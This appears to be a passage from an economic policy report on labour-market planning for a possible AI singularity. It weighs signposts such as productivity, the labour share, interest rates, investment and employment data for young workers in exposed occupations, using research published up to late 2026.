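The reply is right about policies that help in both cases, but such policies are harder to find than it implies. None of the three policies in the regret table is free of regret. If diffusion is fast but machines stop short of parity, the scenario most like a faster version of today's troubles, retraining scores 8 and scalable support scores 6. A ministry that moved money from retraining to scalable support would be asking some of today's displaced workers to accept less effective help in order to prepare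 for a future that might not come. That may be fair, but the ministry should tell those workers it is making this trade-off.

The table omits some harms. A warehouse worker whose hours change every week, or whose manager uses software to time her breaks, still counts as employed in all four futures. Better rules on scheduling and monitoring would help her this year, but a test that scores only jobs and incomes would not measure that benefit.

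## Which economic signs would show that the scenario is arriving, and what do they show now?

By late 2026, no economic statistic showed that a singularity scenario had begun. The clearest change was that American employers were hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Productivity was growing at an ordinary rate. Investment had soared and workers' share of income had fallen, but both have explanations that don't require machines to match human capabilities.

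### What makes a good signpost

If a ministry's best policy depends on how likely machines are to match human capabilities and spread fast, the ministry needs to notice when that becomes more likely. It can use signposts, measurable indicators that planners choose in advance to show which scenario is unfolding. A good signpost takes different values in different scenarios, changes early enough for the ministry to act, and is hard to misread.

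Some obvious economic signs would not clearly distinguish the scenarios. In the employment ministry's imaginary country, workers receive 67% of all pay and profits today. By 2035, their share falls to 18% if machines match human capabilities and spread quickly, but only to 62% if they match them and spread slowly. It falls to 59% if weaker machines spread quickly, so a moderate fall would be weak evidence of what machines can do. Total employment has a similar limitation, because if machines spread slowly it is nearly the same whether or not they match human capabilities. To tell those two slow-diffusion scenarios apart, the ministry would have to test the machines themselves, because a capability that employers don't use has little effect on economic data.

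How much a sign should change the ministry's estimates depends on how much more likely the sign is in one future than in the others. Suppose the ministry gives parity with fast diffusion a 3% chance, then sees a sign that is four times as likely in that future as in the others. The probability rises to 11%, which could be enough to change its choice of policy. If the sign is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 3.6%, and the ministry can keep its current policy.

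Early signs tend to be the easiest to misread. Interest rates and investment can move years before machines match human capabilities because they depend on investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Productivity and the labour share measure what has already happened, so by the time they change, it may be too late to build a benefits system.

| Sign | Business as usual | Singularity scenario | When it should move |
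|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | About 2% a year, with better and worse spells | Far above 2%, because few human hours go into each product | Late |
| Labour share | Drifts slowly | Falls year after year | Late |
| Employment by age and occupation | Beginners suffer in slumps and recover afterwards | Losses start with beginners in office jobs, then reach experienced staff and finally manual workers | Fairly early |
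| Investment | Booms end when returns disappoint | Keeps growing, because machines earn the money for more machines | Early |
| Long-term real interest rates | Low single figures | Several points higher | Earliest, if investors see it coming |

The last column assumes that the machines spread quickly. If they matched human capabilities but spread slowly, most of these signs could look like business as usual for years.

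### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching economic singularity, meaning a point after which advances in computing make growth rise rapidly. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he concluded that it was not near. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of the paper, productivity growth should have been accelerating but was slowing. The share of income going to capital was rising, as the hypothesis requires, but too slowly to suggest a singularity before 2100.

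The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six of his tests and tracks three with current data. The ratings below date from July 2026.

| Test | What it measures | Rating as evidence of a transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutability | How easily capital can replace labour | None, because estimates are hard to keep up to date and interpret |
| Productivity growth | The growth of output per hour, or per unit of labour and capital combined | Neutral |
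| Capital share | The fraction of income that goes to capital | Strong |
| Capital-to-output ratio | How much capital the economy has for each dollar of yearly output | None, because it could move either way |
| Information capital share | How much of the capital stock is computers and software | Mild or strong, depending on the series |
| Unmeasured productivity | Gains that official accounts miss | None, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

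Nordhaus expected the capital-to-output ratio to rise as machines multiplied. The Stanford team points out that it could eventually fall, because each machine would produce more. The earlier calculation of explosive growth supports the team's point. The ratio is now about 3, but it would be 0.75 if the economy grew by 30% a year through investment alone. A planner who waited for the ratio to rise could therefore miss the start of explosive growth.

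The team added other indicators, including real interest rates, electricity generation, and the share of electronics spending that goes to capital rather than labour across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100% if machines could build more machines without human help. The share is flat or slightly falling, so the statistics show no sign of self-reproducing factories.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of its 12 indicators, two count as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The lab's researchers rate each indicator by fitting a trend to data from before 2020, then simulating what would have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading above 95% of the simulations is strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild.

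This method treats the continuation of old trends as evidence that a singularity is arriving. Its two strong ratings are for the capital share and for software and research as a share of business assets, both of which have kept rising as they did before generative AI. The capital share could easily creep upwards for another thirty years without a singularity. The neutral rating for productivity is more informative, because an economic singularity would have to produce faster productivity growth.

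### The interest-rate test

Someone who expects to be far richer in thirty years has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. If most people expect this, savings become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. In a forum post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to infer investors' expectations about AI from interest rates.

The standard formula for the real rate is

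*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in what they consume, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so the rate should also rise if markets fear a catastrophe.

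Because real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of their argument, added evidence from many countries that long-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth.

The test is much less sensitive when investors are unsure. For example, someone might buy a bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years. If growth explodes soon, she will be so rich by then that $1,000 will hardly matter to her, and if AI has killed her it won't matter at all. If she thinks the probability of one or the other is *p*, she values the bond almost as if it had a probability *p* of never paying. Its yearly return then has to rise by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30 to compensate her. That is 0.7 percentage points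 if *p* is 20%, 2.3 points if it is 50% and 7.7 points if it is 90%. So investors could think explosive growth had a one-in-five chance, and the rate might still move no more than it would after an ordinary change in government borrowing.

Interest rates also might not rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new and better goods, not just more of the same ones. More of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but someone who expects to be able to buy a cure for dementia in 2045 has a good reason to save for it. People who fear extinction may also keep saving for the futures in which they survive.

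The most important objection for labour planning concerns who gets richer. If wages collapse and the gains go to the owners of machines, a worker who foresees this should save as much as she can while she still has a salary, and that saving pushes interest rates down. The formula misses this effect because it treats everyone as one person with an average income.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds as a sign, and rates it as mild evidence that the scenario is arriving because it is elevated but still within its historical range. Heavy government borrowing or a central bank fighting inflation could explain today's level equally well, so it hardly helps to distinguish between the scenarios. A rise of five percentage points could distinguish between them, because it would be hard to explain without a big change in expected growth.

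### The investment boom

Investors' spending shows more confidence in AI than bond prices do. Five American technology companies spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. They are projected to spend $800 billion or more in 2026, which exceeds the cash their businesses generate. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the data centres now in prospect would require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year. The railway, electricity and motorway booms were all smaller relative to the economy.

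But those booms happened without a singularity. Investors may expect AI to be only as useful as railways, or they may be mistaken, as many railway investors were. The growing use of debt means that a disappointment could end the boom abruptly. Parity with fast diffusion probably requires heavy investment to build the machines. A collapse in spending would therefore be stronger evidence against that scenario than the boom is for it.

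The boom has also had little effect on the economy so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment, and imports don't add to American output. The accompanying stock market boom makes shareholders spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

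These are effects of spending on AI, and spending the same money on imported yachts and domestic marinas would have had similar effects. Furman left out any gains from using AI at work, and calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". His account also gives another reason for high interest rates. The boom adds demand to an economy that was already at full employment with inflation above target, and the central bank raises rates to restrain that demand. AI can therefore push rates up even if nobody expects a singularity.

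### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then compares employment in each group by age.

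Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%.

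Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it as an assistant. This pattern fits AI as the cause, because there is no obvious reason for a general slump to affect the two groups of occupations differently.

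Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested a different cause, the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to rates, and the shortfall between the groups most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 percentage points. But the sensitivity measure mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how high rates affected software and consulting firms. In an earlier reply to the interest-rate argument, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that rates affect overall employment but doubt that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

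Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. In their data from online professional profiles and job advertisements, controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and hiring. In the payroll data, the same adjustment reduces the shortfall only from 18 points to 15.

Controlling for education weakens the AI explanation most. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the shortfall to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have left young graduates less well prepared, which would hurt exposed occupations because they employ so many of them. But AI may also be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

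Morgan Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Over-hiring in the pandemic explains some of this. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT appeared only a month before the end of that year.

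Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in payroll data from ADP's clients but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks.

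AI probably explains part of the American gap, but nobody can yet say how much. Even if AI explained the whole gap, that would still be consistent with a future in which machines stay short of human parity, because such machines could also do beginners' routine work. Experienced workers in the same occupations falling behind too would distinguish the scenarios much better. The ministry could check for this every month, since the Stanford team keeps its payroll figures up to date.

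### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, looked at workers of all ages. It estimates that the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. The actual number is 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The researchers think most of the missing workers were never hired, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. AI is one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

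The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs assumes that white-collar employment would have continued its past trend. If its annual growth rate after 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points lower anyway, for instance because companies were moving office work abroad, no jobs would be missing. A simple count of jobs is more reliable. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 came soon after the pandemic hiring boom, so some decline was likely.

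In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it barely changed. Interest rates could explain this difference only if they affected entry-level hiring more in those industries, which is possible but a more complicated explanation.

Call centres are a useful test of whether work has simply moved abroad, because companies have been offshoring them for decades. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the worldwide total, so offshoring can't easily explain the fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income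 countries Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is still slow enough for employers to manage mostly by not replacing people who leave. The Philippines, one of the main destinations for this work, may not have lost any jobs yet. Its industry association told The Straits Times that contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Customer service is among the easiest jobs for a language model, so it should shrink in every scenario in which AI is useful, and its decline is only weak evidence for a singularity scenario. Stable employment in customer service would have been strong evidence against one.

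### Productivity and the labour share

If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, the economy would produce more per hour of human work. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published the figure in November, put this growth at the low end of the range for the past two years.

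Growth of 2.1% in output per worker rules out that a singularity scenario with fast diffusion is already under way, but it cannot be used to predict what will happen in 2030. In the ministry's version of the scenario, about 860,000 of 10 million people leave work each year, so output per worker would rise by about 9% in the first year even if total output stood still.

It doesn't rule out smaller effects. If AI were now doing all the work of the 1.5 million missing white-collar workers, output per worker would be about 1% higher, since the United States employs roughly 160 million people. That is less than 0.3 percentage points a year since April 2023, which is smaller than ordinary fluctuations in productivity. Faster growth would not necessarily be due to AI either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues attribute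 the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI. They also found that most firms use AI little or not at all, and that its effects on the labour market so far look small and mixed.

The change in workers' share of income looks more dramatic. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The economic models discussed earlier start from a labour share of about two-thirds, but they define it differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

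Several things besides automation push this measure down. Gross income includes depreciation, the yearly loss in value of buildings and equipment, and AI chips lose their value quickly. If an economy earns 100 and pays workers 50, and a new data centre then earns 1, just enough to cover its depreciation, the workers' share drops to 49.5% although nobody's pay has changed. Import tariffs, which the United States raised in 2025, also count towards gross income but go to the government. Profits may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition, and imports have held down factory wages for decades.

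The speed at which the share falls would be a better sign than its level, even if that level breaks a record that has stood since 1929. For the share to halve by 2035, it would have to drop by almost three percentage points every year. Tariffs and depreciation could hardly sustain a fall that fast, whereas a drop of a tenth of a point a year would fit business as usual.
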